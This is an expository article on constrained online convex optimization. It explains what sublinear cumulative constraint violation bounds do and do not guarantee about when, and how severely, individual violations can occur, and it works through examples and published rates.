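# When violations can occur under a sublinear cumulative violation bound

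## What does a cumulative violation bound promise?

In online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, an algorithm called the *learner* makes repeated decisions under uncertainty and receives information about the loss from each action. In constrained online learning, each action must also respect a limit, such as a ceiling on the risk of a portfolio. *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) lists that case among the applications, along with cloud computing and robot path planning. Many of the field's algorithms break the limit in some rounds. Their designers prove a *cumulative violation bound*, which sets a maximum for the total violation over the whole run, rather than proving that every action is safe. The bound usually grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average violation per round shrinks toward zero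 as the run gets longer.

### The game

The standard version, as Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier*, set it out, lasts $T$ rounds, and $T$ is the *horizon*. In round $t$ the learner picks an action $x_t$ from a fixed set $X$, which may have any number $d$ of dimensions. Only then does the environment reveal a cost function $f_t$ and a constraint function $g_t$. The learner pays $f_t(x_t)$. The action meets the constraint of that round if $g_t(x_t) \leq 0$, and any excess above zero is the *violation*:

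$$v_t = \max(g_t(x_t),\, 0).$$

Theorists usually say that an adversary picks the functions. They mean that the guarantee must hold for every permitted sequence of functions, including one that reacts to the learner's earlier choices.

Some violation is unavoidable because the learner acts before the environment reveals the constraint. Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1. If the learner's first action is 1/2 or above, the environment can reveal the constraint $x \leq 0$, and if it is below 1/2, the environment can reveal $x \geq 1$. Either way, the violation in the first round is at least 1/2, even though a safe action was available.

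A low violation total would often be an easy target on its own, since the learner could retreat to the most cautious corner of the action set and stay there. So the theory scores cost as well. *Regret* is the learner's total cost minus that of the best fixed action that meets every constraint:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{x \in X^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x),$$

where $X^*$ contains the actions that satisfy all $T$ constraints. An algorithm counts as good when regret and total violation both grow more slowly than $T$.

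### The standard assumptions

Nearly every result in this literature assumes the same few conditions, including that the costs and constraints are convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The slope of a convex function at one point gives reliable information about the whole function. Convexity also guarantees that the safe set has a single point closest to any given action.

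Each function also changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, and no two actions are more than $D$ apart. These two bounds determine the *violation cap* $F$, the largest violation possible in one round. Some action $x^*$ meets the constraint, so $g_t(x_t)$ exceeds $g_t(x^*) \leq 0$ by at most $G$ times the distance between $x_t$ and $x^*$. That distance is at most $D$, so $v_t \leq GD$, and $F = GD$.

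That argument already uses the remaining assumption, that at least one action satisfies the constraints of all rounds. Without this assumption, the environment could repeat the opening example in every round, and the total violation would be at least $T/2$ whatever the learner did. The assumption rules this out because the environment can never impose $x \geq 1$ after it has revealed $x \leq 0$.

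Some theorems also assume *Slater's condition*, which requires an action that meets every constraint with a margin $\varepsilon$. This assumption can make a bound look better than it is. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites an earlier bound for randomly drawn constraints that is proportional to $\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$, so a margin of 0.01 multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by 100.

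### Two ways to add up violations

The total can take either of two forms:

$$\text{positive-part sum} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(g_t(x_t),\, 0), \qquad \text{cancelling sum} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t).$$

The *positive-part sum*, also known as hard violation, adds up only the excesses. In the *cancelling sum*, or soft violation, slack in a safe round offsets excess in an unsafe one. *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a run in which the first constraint value is −1,000 and the next thousand are all +1. The cancelling sum never rises above zero, although the learner breaks the constraint in every round except the first. The positive-part sum is 1,000. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses a sequence that alternates between −1 and +1 for the same purpose. That sequence ends with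 a cancelling sum of zero and a positive-part sum of $T/2$.

The cancelling sum is reasonable for a budget, because money that a firm saves in March can cover an overspend in April, but a low dose of a drug on Monday does not undo an overdose on Tuesday. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend the stricter positive-part sum for safety-critical uses. Bounding this sum is also a stronger guarantee, because any limit on it also limits the cancelling sum.

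### What square-root growth means

Most of the bounds have the form $O(\sqrt{T})$, which means that the total violation over $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$ independent of $T$. Making the run four times as long doubles the bound on the total violation and halves the bound on the average per round. If $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $C = 1$, the total is at most 1,000 and the average at most 0.001.

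The running example has a horizon $T$ of 1,000,000 rounds, a violation cap $F$ of 1, and a cumulative violation bound $B$ of 1,000 on the positive-part sum. The bound guarantees only that $v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_T \leq 1{,}000$. All rounds count equally toward this sum, and the bound does not specify when any violation occurs.

A constant of 1 is optimistic. The main theorem of Sinha and Vaze guarantees a total violation of at most $4GD\sqrt{T}\,\ln(2(1+2T))$. With $GD = 1$ and a million rounds, this bound is about 60,800, or 0.06 per round on average. Bounds proved this way are often loose, so the algorithm may do much better in practice.

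### Why designers accept violations

A learner can avoid violations if it knows the constraint in advance and the constraint never changes. Zinkevich's 2003 method, online gradient descent with projection, takes a step that lowers the latest loss and then moves to the nearest safe point, so its choices always stay in the safe set. But finding the nearest safe point is an optimization problem that the learner has to solve in every round. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, give the example of learning a positive semidefinite matrix, where each projection takes a full eigendecomposition. To save computing time, they proposed skipping the exact projection and allowing violations in individual rounds, as long as the constraint holds in the long run.

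The other reason for violations is that a learner cannot project onto a set the environment has yet to reveal, however much computing it does. At best it can stay one step behind, as the algorithm in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) does. After each round, the algorithm computes a point that satisfies every constraint so far and plays it in the next round. If the new constraint rules the point out, the violation is at most the steepness $G$ times the distance to the replacement. The total violation is then at most $G$ times the length of the path that these points trace, so the proof reduces to bounding that length.

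### The rates from 2009 to 2026

Zinkevich's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm improves on that order in the worst case for general convex costs. The open question has been how small the cumulative violation can be while regret stays at order $\sqrt{T}$.

In 2009, Mannor and colleagues ruled out the most ambitious version, which compares the learner with the best action whose constraint values add up to at most zero over the whole horizon. Such an action may break the constraint in many rounds and make up for it in others. As Yu and colleagues recount, no online algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear against this comparator. The definition of regret above therefore admits only actions that meet the constraint in every round. Work on bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the outcome of the chosen action, has often lowered the reward target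 instead. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), the leading results there compete with a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the optimal reward, where $\rho$ is the margin by which some strategy satisfies the constraints. With a margin of 0.25, the target is a fifth of the optimal reward.

For a known, fixed constraint, Mahdavi and colleagues (2011 preprint, journal article 2012) obtained $\sqrt{T}$ regret with a cancelling sum of order $T^{3/4}$. They also showed that if the learner adds a penalty for violations to the cost and gives it a constant weight, then for any weight, some sequence of costs makes either the regret or the violation grow in proportion to $T$. Their algorithm instead adjusts the weight, called the *multiplier*, in response to the violations so far. In a 2016 preprint, Yu and Neely reduced the cancelling sum to a constant under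 Slater's condition.

In 2022, Guo and colleagues moved to the positive-part sum. They did not let slack offset violations, and they kept the multiplier above a rising floor so that the learner would not choose aggressive actions after a period with few violations. Their bound on total violation is constant for a fixed constraint, even one the learner does not know beforehand, and $T^{3/4}$ for constraints that change arbitrarily. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze lowered the bound for changing constraints to $\sqrt{T}\log T$ without assuming Slater's condition. Their algorithm combines cost and constraint into one function and increases the weight on the constraint exponentially with the accumulated violation.

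A designer can also reduce violation by accepting more regret. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, control this trade-off with a tunable exponent $\beta$. Ignoring logarithmic and dimension-dependent factors, regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + T^{\beta}$ and violation is of order $T^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 3/4$ and a million rounds, the violation term is about 32 and the $T^{\beta}$ term in the regret is about 31,600.

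In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues proved that an existing algorithm has a total violation of at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$ in two dimensions, with regret still of order $\sqrt{T}$. Most people in the field had expected a violation of at least order $\sqrt{T}$. The algorithm takes a gradient step and then projects onto the set of actions that satisfy every constraint so far. In the same paper they conjectured that its total violation in two dimensions is constant, but by July they had refuted this. In *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) constructed a sequence that forces a total violation of order $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ on the algorithm, which is $T^{1/4}$ when $d = 2$.

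Sarkar and Sinha reached $\sqrt{T}$ without the logarithm in the spring for any fixed dimension $d$, but their constant can grow faster than any polynomial in $d$. In late summer, Sarkar and Chakrabartty replaced that constant with a factor of order $\sqrt{d\log(1+d)}$. Their algorithm must solve a constrained minimization problem exactly in every round, which brings back the computational burden that Mahdavi and colleagues set out to avoid.

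All the results in the following table keep regret at order $\sqrt{T}$. The last column leaves out constants and dimension factors.

| Result | Constraint | Sum | Growth of the total | At $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | fixed, known | cancelling | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,623 |
| Guo and colleagues | fixed | positive-part | constant | no growth |
| Guo and colleagues | changing | positive-part | $T^{3/4}$ | 31,623 |
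| Sinha and Vaze | changing | positive-part | $\sqrt{T}\log T$ | 13,816 |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty | changing, any dimension | positive-part | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Balasundaram and colleagues | changing, two dimensions | positive-part | $T^{1/3}$ | 100 |

Nobody has shown that $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible in three or more dimensions. The strongest lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues cite for algorithms in general is of order $\sqrt{d}$, which does not grow with the horizon.

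These rates also depend on exact measurement of the constraint. In September 2026 Aggarwal studied a learner that observes the constraint value with random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the learner does not know the distribution of the error, then for every algorithm there is a case in which either the expected regret or the expected positive-part sum is at least $\min(\sigma, 1)\,T/6$. The proof uses the fact that the learner cannot tell a constraint that shifts at random each round from a fixed one measured with error. In the running example, $\sigma = 0.1$ makes this lower bound about 16,700. Noise affects the cancelling sum much less. Aggarwal bounds even its largest value over any stretch of consecutive rounds by order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ in expectation, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

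## How bad can a single round be?

A cumulative violation bound is compatible with many different histories. With a violation cap $F$ and a limit $B$ on the positive-part sum, it admits every sequence of violations that satisfies

$$0 \leq v_t \leq F \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_T \leq B.$$

Any reordering of a sequence in this set is also in the set. A particular algorithm may be unable to produce the worst sequences, but showing this requires analyzing the algorithm, because the bound alone does not exclude them.

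### The worst single round

No single violation can exceed $F$, and none can exceed the total, which is at most $B$, so $v_t \leq \min(F, B)$. A run reaches this limit if it breaks the constraint once, by $\min(F, B)$, and never again. In the running example, with $F = 1$ and $B = 1{,}000$, the largest possible violation in a single round is therefore 1. This is the cap $F$, which applies to every algorithm, with or without a bound on the total.

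A cumulative bound restricts individual rounds only if it is smaller than the cap. A bound of 0.2, for example, would limit the violation in every round to 0.2. The published bounds are far larger. Sinha and Vaze's formula gives about seven times the cap for a run of one round and grows with the length of the run. The two-dimensional bound of Balasundaram and colleagues starts at four times the cap. When the constraint is revealed only after the action, better proofs could not make a bound restrict single rounds much more tightly. In the earlier game with actions from 0 to 1, the cap is 1 and the environment can force a violation of 1/2 in the first round, so every valid bound for that game is at least half the cap.

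A serious failure can occur even when the total violation doesn't grow with the horizon. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a scheduler has to refresh each sensor's data before a deadline. The total violation is 1 for every horizon, all from one round in which a sensor misses its deadline. The multiplier starts at zero, so the scheduler ignores the constraint in its first step, and the multiplier rises only after the deadline is missed. A single missed deadline can trip a circuit breaker or destabilize a controller. The paper's algorithm therefore projects onto the safe set in every round, which requires the scheduler to know that set before it acts.

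### How many rounds can be bad

The bound does limit the number of bad rounds. Pick a threshold $\varepsilon > 0$ and let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of rounds with a violation of at least $\varepsilon$. Those rounds alone contribute at least $\varepsilon N_\varepsilon$ to the total, so

$$N_\varepsilon \leq \frac{B}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the running example, each of the following histories uses up the bound exactly.

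| Rounds in violation | Size of each violation | Share of all rounds | Total | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Whether these histories are equally bad depends on how harm grows with the size of a violation. If a factory pays a fixed charge per tonne of excess emissions, it owes the same amount in all three. If a crane's cable snaps when the load exceeds the limit by 0.5, the first history contains 1,000 accidents and the others none. The positive-part sum treats harm as proportional to the excess, which seems wrong for many physical hazards. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, bound the sum of squared violations instead, which gives large violations more weight.

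Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out the same problem with regret in reinforcement learning in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. In their drug treatment example, a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects. They also note that such bounds grow with the number of episodes, so an algorithm with the best possible regret may still give infinitely many patients the worst available treatment. Similarly, with $B = \sqrt{T}$, the counting rule allows 1,000 full violations in a million rounds and 10,000 in a hundred million, even though the average violation falls by a factor of ten.

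With a realistic constant, the rule is much looser. Sinha and Vaze's bound of about 60,800 for a million rounds allows about 60,800 full violations, or violations of 0.1 in about 608,000 rounds, more than half of the run.

### What cancellation adds

Everything so far assumes a limit on the positive-part sum. A limit on the cancelling sum permits far more, because every safe round with some slack pays for violations elsewhere. Suppose that each safe round has slack $s$, so that its constraint value is $-s$, and that each unsafe round exceeds the limit by $\varepsilon$. If a fraction $p$ of the rounds is unsafe, the average constraint value is $p\varepsilon - (1-p)s$. This is zero when

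$$p = \frac{s}{\varepsilon + s}.$$

For full violations in the running example, $\varepsilon = 1$ and the fraction is $s/(1+s)$. Each run in the next table lasts a million rounds and has a cancelling sum of zero, up to rounding.

| Slack in safe rounds | Size of each violation | Share of rounds in violation | Positive-part sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1% | 90,909 |
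| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 9,901 |

The formula for $p$ does not include the horizon $T$, so a longer run does not reduce the share of violated rounds. The size of the bound also has little effect. With slack of 0.1, raising the permitted total violation from zero to 1,000 adds only about 900 full violations to the 90,909.

The top row of the table is for the alternating sequence of −1 and +1 from Aggarwal. In that sequence, the largest overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds is 1, so a battery that stores one unit could cover every shortfall.

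In reinforcement learning, a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, runs for a whole episode of many steps. Safety is often the stated reason for adding constraints, but Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) object in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that many guarantees still allow cancellation between episodes.

Cancellation also allows a learner with a guarantee of "zero constraint violation" to break the constraint in some rounds. Kim and Lee (2023) use that phrase in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* for an algorithm that replaces the real limit with a slightly stricter one, adding a margin of $C/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. The margin lowers the total violation by order $C\sqrt{T}$ and raises regret by the same order. For a large enough $C$ and a long enough run, the expected total, with slack counted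 as negative violation, is at most zero. Half the rounds of such a run could still be full violations if the other half had slack of 1.

### Expected totals

Kim and Lee's result is also weaker than it looks because it holds only in expectation. When the constraints are random, the measurements are noisy or the learner randomizes, a theorem may bound only the average total violation over all possible runs. Sinha and Vaze's bound, however, holds in every run.

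Suppose the expected positive-part sum is at most 1,000. The learner could then be safe in 999 runs out of 1,000 and violate the constraint fully in all million rounds of the remaining run. The expected total is $1{,}000{,}000/1{,}000 = 1{,}000$, which meets the bound. A company with a thousand copies of the system could see one copy fail from beginning to end without contradicting the theorem. In general, such a run can have probability up to $B/(FT)$. If $B$ is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, making the run a hundred times longer lowers this maximum only tenfold.

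The example is artificial, but something similar happens to regret in bandit problems. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret, which grows only like $\log T$. For a wide range of reward distributions, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ is roughly $1/x$, even for $x$ proportional to $T$. The probability of a run with regret proportional to $T$ is therefore roughly $1/T$, too small to change the $\log T$ growth of expected regret. In these runs, the best action typically gives poor rewards in its first few trials, and the algorithm then rarely tries it again. More exploration makes such runs rarer but raises expected regret.

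*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes of rewards. It mentions clinical trials, where one unlucky run could expose many patients to an inferior treatment. Both papers show that a low expected total is weak evidence against rare disasters, but they study regret, so they do not show that constrained learners have equally heavy tails.

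In reinforcement learning, the definition of a violation can also involve an expectation. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, define the violation in an episode as the excess of the policy's *expected* cost over the limit. For example, an episode might have ten steps that each cost between 0 and 1, with a limit of 1 on the total. A policy with a total cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 10 in the rest has an expected cost of 1. Its violation is therefore zero, even under the positive-part sum, although one episode in ten exceeds the limit by 9.

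### High-probability totals

A high-probability bound limits the total to $B$ in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs. The remaining runs have no limit except $FT$, the total when every round is a full violation. With $B = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one run in a hundred could consist of a million full violations. The expected total could then reach $0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$, about eleven times $B$. For a fixed $\delta$, this worst case grows in proportion to $T$. Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm can likewise satisfy a high-probability regret bound and still have expected regret proportional to the number of episodes. To keep the uncovered runs from adding more than one full violation to the expected total, a designer has to set $\delta$ to at most $1/T$, which is one in a million here.

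Such a small $\delta$ is useful only if the bound grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. Markov's inequality is the simplest way to turn an expected bound into a high-probability one. It applies the counting rule to runs instead of rounds, so at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs can have a total of $B/\delta$ or more. With an expected total of 1,000 and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is a million, which excludes nothing. Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, obtain a violation bound with this factor of $1/\delta$ and point out that the conversion cannot improve on that factor.

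They leave a logarithmic factor as an open problem, but Yu, Neely and Wei had already proved a bound of order $\sqrt{T}\log T\,\log(1/\delta)$ in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017) by analyzing the multiplier directly. If $\delta$ is one in a million, $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 14. In their 2026 work without Slater's condition, Yu and colleagues prove a high-probability bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. In that work, the designer has to choose $\delta$ before the run because the algorithm's settings depend on it. All three results concern randomly drawn constraints and the cancelling sum, so even the runs that meet the bound, which have probability at least $1 - \delta$, can contain many full violations.

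### What the bound does give

A bound on the positive-part sum guarantees that most rounds have at most a small violation. By the counting rule, the fraction of rounds with a violation of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $B/(\varepsilon T)$. In the running example, at least 99% of rounds have violations below 0.1, and at least 90% have violations below 0.01. For any fixed threshold, the fraction of rounds with violations above it tends to zero as the horizon grows. This is a precise version of the common statement that sublinear violation means the constraints hold on average, which appears, for example, in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026).

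A bound on the average constraint value is sometimes enough. Suppose the constraint is fixed and convex, and the learner trains in a simulator where violations do no harm. An engineer can then deploy the average of all the actions the learner played. By convexity, the constraint value of that average action is at most the average of the constraint values, which is at most $B/T = 0.001$. This holds however the violations clustered during training, and it requires only a bound on the cancelling sum. Kim and Lee describe this use of the averaged action for constraints that hold in expectation.

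The guarantee for a typical round is less useful when the learner acts in the real world while it learns. If someone picks one of the million rounds at random, the chance of a violation of 0.1 or more is at most 1%. But that probability applies only to a random pick. For a patient whom the algorithm treats in round 312,407, the bound still permits a violation of $F$. Random checks can also easily miss violations. In the history with 1,000 full violations, an inspector who examines 100 random rounds finds no violation about 90% of the time.

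## Can the violations all come early, or all come late?

The answer depends on the rounds at which the bound holds. A *horizon bound* sets one limit for the whole run, such as $C\sqrt{T}$. An *anytime bound* limits the total at every round $t$ by a number that depends only on $t$, such as $C\sqrt{t}$. For simplicity, the schedules in this section use $F = C = 1$, so a full violation counts as 1 and the two limits are $\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{t}$.

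### All at the start

Over a million rounds, the horizon bound permits a full violation in each of the first 1,000 rounds, followed by 999,000 safe rounds. A learner choosing doses at a clinic could overdose the first 1,000 patients without breaking the bound.

An anytime bound prevents the violations from all coming early. The total violation after round $t$ is at most $\sqrt{t}$, so the $k$-th full violation cannot come before round $k^2$. A learner that commits each full violation as early as possible does so in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

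| Rounds so far | Most full violations, horizon bound | Most full violations, anytime bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The learner can also reach the anytime limit in every round, with a violation of $\sqrt{t} - \sqrt{t-1}$ in round $t$. The violation is then 1 in the first round, 0.41 in the second, 0.05 in round 100 and 0.0005 in round one million. The bound does not require this steady improvement, although a vanishing average suggests it.

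"Anytime" has a second, far stronger meaning in this literature. Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, use it for a learner that meets a fixed constraint in every round.

The main theorem of Sinha and Vaze limits regret at every round, but limits violation only at the end. A step in their proof does limit the violation total at an intermediate round $t$. With $GD = 1$, that limit is

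$$4\sqrt{T}\,\ln\frac{1 + 2t}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{t/T}}.$$

Only the logarithm depends on $t$, and the factor $\sqrt{T}$ applies in full from the first round. In a run of a million rounds, the limit at round 1,000 is about 30,500, thirty times the total from violating the constraint in full every round. The limit rules out no pattern of violations until about round 46,200.

An algorithm tuned to the horizon does not have to leave the early rounds this open. Sarkar and Chakrabartty also set a parameter in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, but their bound on the path length holds for any value of that parameter and any length of run. It follows that the total violation through round $t$ is at most

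$$GD\rho\left(1 + \frac{t}{\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ depends only on the dimension. In a run of a million rounds, this limit is $2GD\rho$ at round 1,000 and $1{,}001\,GD\rho$ at the end. The trouble comes if the run outlasts its planned horizon, because the limit keeps growing in a straight line. At a hundred million rounds it is ten times what the same algorithm would guarantee if the designer had planned for that length.

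### All at the end

Suppose the learner has an anytime bound of $\sqrt{t}$ and has been safe for a million rounds. The limit at round 1,001,000 is 1,000.5, so the bound permits a full violation in every round from 1,000,001 to 1,001,000.

In general, the largest total violation that an anytime bound of $C\sqrt{t}$ permits within rounds $s+1$ to $s+w$ is

$$\min\left(wF,\; C\sqrt{s+w}\right).$$

The total cannot be larger, because each of the $w$ rounds adds at most $F$ and the cumulative violation through round $s+w$ is at most $C\sqrt{s+w}$. The learner reaches this maximum by staying safe for $s$ rounds and then violating the constraint by $F$ per round until its cumulative violation reaches the limit. After that, it violates the constraint in each round by the amount the limit grows, which by then is less than $F$. Under a horizon bound, the corresponding maximum is $\min(wF, B)$ for every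 window of $w$ rounds.

The longest permitted run of violations therefore grows with the number of safe rounds before it. With $F = C = 1$, a run of full violations after $s$ safe rounds can last at most $(1 + \sqrt{1+4s})/2$ rounds, rounded down, or roughly $\sqrt{s}$. The last two columns assume one round per second.

| Safe rounds before the burst | Longest burst | Safe period | Length of burst |
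|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 11.6 days | 16.7 minutes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 31,623 | 31.7 years | 8.8 hours |

People usually take a long clean record as a reason to expect fewer failures. Under this bound, it only makes a longer failure permissible.

The window formula also shows how far back an operator has to look for the bound to limit the recent average violation. After a million rounds, the bound guarantees an average of at most 0.01 only over a window of at least 105,000 rounds. After a hundred million rounds, the window has to be about a million rounds long. Over any window shorter than about $\sqrt{s}$ rounds, the average violation can be as high as 1.

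A limit on the cancelling sum permits much longer late bursts. If the learner has slack of 0.1 in each of a million safe rounds, it accumulates a total slack of 100,000, and an anytime bound of $\sqrt{t}$ on the cancelling sum then permits about 101,000 full violations in a row. The length of this burst grows in proportion to the number of safe rounds rather than to its square root. With a horizon bound, the learner could instead violate the constraint in full for the first 90,000 rounds and build up the slack afterwards.

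For bounds that hold only with high probability, it also matters whether the probability covers one round or the whole run. Dann and colleagues distinguish a limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$ at each horizon separately from one that holds with probability $1-\delta$ at all horizons together. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a hundred copies of a system, the copies could satisfy the weaker version even if they exceeded the limit one at a time until every copy had done so. Under the stronger version, the expected number of copies that ever exceed the limit is at most one.

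### Bursts that come back

More bursts can follow the late burst. Let burst $k$ consist of $2^{k-1}$ consecutive full violations, starting just after round $4^k$, and let the learner be safe in all other rounds.

| Burst | Rounds | Length | Total afterwards | Limit $\sqrt{t}$ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 17 to 18 | 2 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1,025 to 1,040 | 16 | 31 | 32.2 |
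| 10 | 1,048,577 to 1,049,088 | 512 | 1,023 | 1,024.2 |
| 15 | 1,073,741,825 to 1,073,758,208 | 16,384 | 32,767 | 32,768.2 |

This schedule meets the anytime bound at every round. After $k$ bursts the total is $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1$, and it stays there until the next burst. Burst $k$ starts after round $4^k$, so the limit is above $2^k$ from then on.

Each burst is one round longer than all the earlier bursts combined. The average violation still tends to zero because the safe periods roughly quadruple in length while the bursts only double. It is about 0.001 after the tenth burst and 0.00003 after the fifteenth. But the learner is never permanently safe, because a longer burst always follows.

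The *doubling trick*, a standard way of building anytime algorithms, could produce a similar pattern. Sinha and Vaze suggest it for when the horizon is unknown. It runs an algorithm for a guessed number of rounds, then restarts it with a guess twice as large. If each phase has a horizon bound equal to the square root of its length, the total violation through any round $t$ is at most about $3.4\sqrt{t}$. But all the violations in a phase can come at its start, so the phase that begins at round 1,048,576 could open with 1,024 full violations.

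Restarts also make such bursts more plausible, because the algorithm discards what it has learned. In *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sarkar and Sinha (2025) list this and other objections to the doubling trick and propose an algorithm that needs neither restarts nor a known horizon.

### What a proved anytime bound permits

Sarkar and Sinha start from the algorithm of Sinha and Vaze, which computes its penalty from the potential $e^{\lambda Q} - 1$, where $Q$ is the tally of violations so far. The earlier algorithm fixes $\lambda$ at $1/(2\sqrt{T})$ before the run, which requires knowing $T$. The new one uses a value $\lambda_t$ that shrinks as the run goes on:

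$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{\log t + 1}\,\bigl(\log(\log t + 1) + 1\bigr)}.$$

The proof requires that the potential never fall, but it does fall if $\lambda$ shrinks while the tally stays the same. Sarkar and Sinha therefore multiply the old tally by $\lambda_{t-1}/\lambda_t$ in each round before they add the new violation. The tally then overstates the true total, so any limit on the tally also limits the total. By round one million, a violation from the first round counts about 14,000 times in the tally.

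With this change, regret is of order $\sqrt{t}$ and total violation is of order $\sqrt{t}$ up to logarithmic factors, at every round. Sarkar and Sinha scale the constraints so that one round costs at most 1/2. In that scaling, the total violation through round $t$ is at most

$$4\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{\log t + 1}\,\bigl(\log(\log t + 1) + 1\bigr)\log 4t.$$

The logarithmic factors matter more than the square root for a long time. At round one million their product is about 216, or 865 with the leading factor of 4. A learner that violates the constraint in full every round accumulates a total violation of only $t/2$, so the bound rules out nothing until it falls below $t/2$, after about 4.11 million rounds.

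| Round $t$ | Bound | Total if every round is a full violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 12,700 | 800 |
| 1,000,000 | 865,000 | 500,000 |
| 4,110,000 | 2,055,000 | 2,055,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 53,200,000 | 500,000,000 |

The proof rules out somewhat more than the theorem does, because it gives early violations extra weight. If every round from the first were a full violation, the sequence would contradict the proof by round 500,000. The proof restricts late bursts little more than the theorem does, because it counts recent violations at close to their actual size. After a billion safe rounds, the bound still permits more than a hundred million full violations in a row.

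Sarkar and Sinha also tested the algorithm on a simulated network with 191 nodes and 1,200 links. In each of 1,600 rounds, the learner picked a route to keep delays low while meeting a bandwidth requirement, and the links' delay and bandwidth varied randomly between rounds. The new algorithm had lower regret and lower total violation than the version tuned to the horizon. The doubling trick did worst, and its disadvantage grew with each restart. Sarkar and Sinha attribute the new algorithm's good result to heavier penalties in the early rounds. That seems plausible, but the theorem cannot explain the result, because at 1,600 rounds its limit on total violation is about sixteen times the largest total any learner could reach. Random fluctuations are also a milder test than an adversary that reacts to the learner.

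Much tighter anytime bounds exist in two dimensions. Balasundaram and colleagues analyzed an algorithm whose step size depends on the current round, not the horizon, so its limit of $4GD\,t^{1/3}$ holds at every round. With $GD = 1$, this limit falls below the largest possible total after eight rounds. It permits a burst of 400 full violations after a million safe rounds, or 4,000 after a billion.

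An adversary can still make this method violate the constraint throughout a run. In the lower-bound construction of Balasundaram and colleagues, the environment divides the run into phases and starts each one with a new constraint that excludes the learner's current action. The costs then push the learner toward the action that the next constraint will exclude. Ignoring constant factors, a run of a million rounds in two dimensions has about 31,600 phases of 32 rounds each, and each new constraint causes a violation of about 1/4,000 of the cap. These violations are tiny and evenly spaced, unlike the permitted bursts, but they continue until the end of the run.

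### Slower growth does not stop the large violations

A slower-growing bound makes large violations rarer, but they can still continue forever. Dann and colleagues prove this for regret in reinforcement learning. Suppose the limit $L(k)$ on total regret after $k$ episodes never decreases and grows without bound, however slowly. Then there is a problem and an algorithm that stays within the limit and still makes infinitely many mistakes of a fixed size.

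The proof takes a problem with a policy that falls short of the best one by $\varepsilon$. The learner plays the best policy in every episode except those in which

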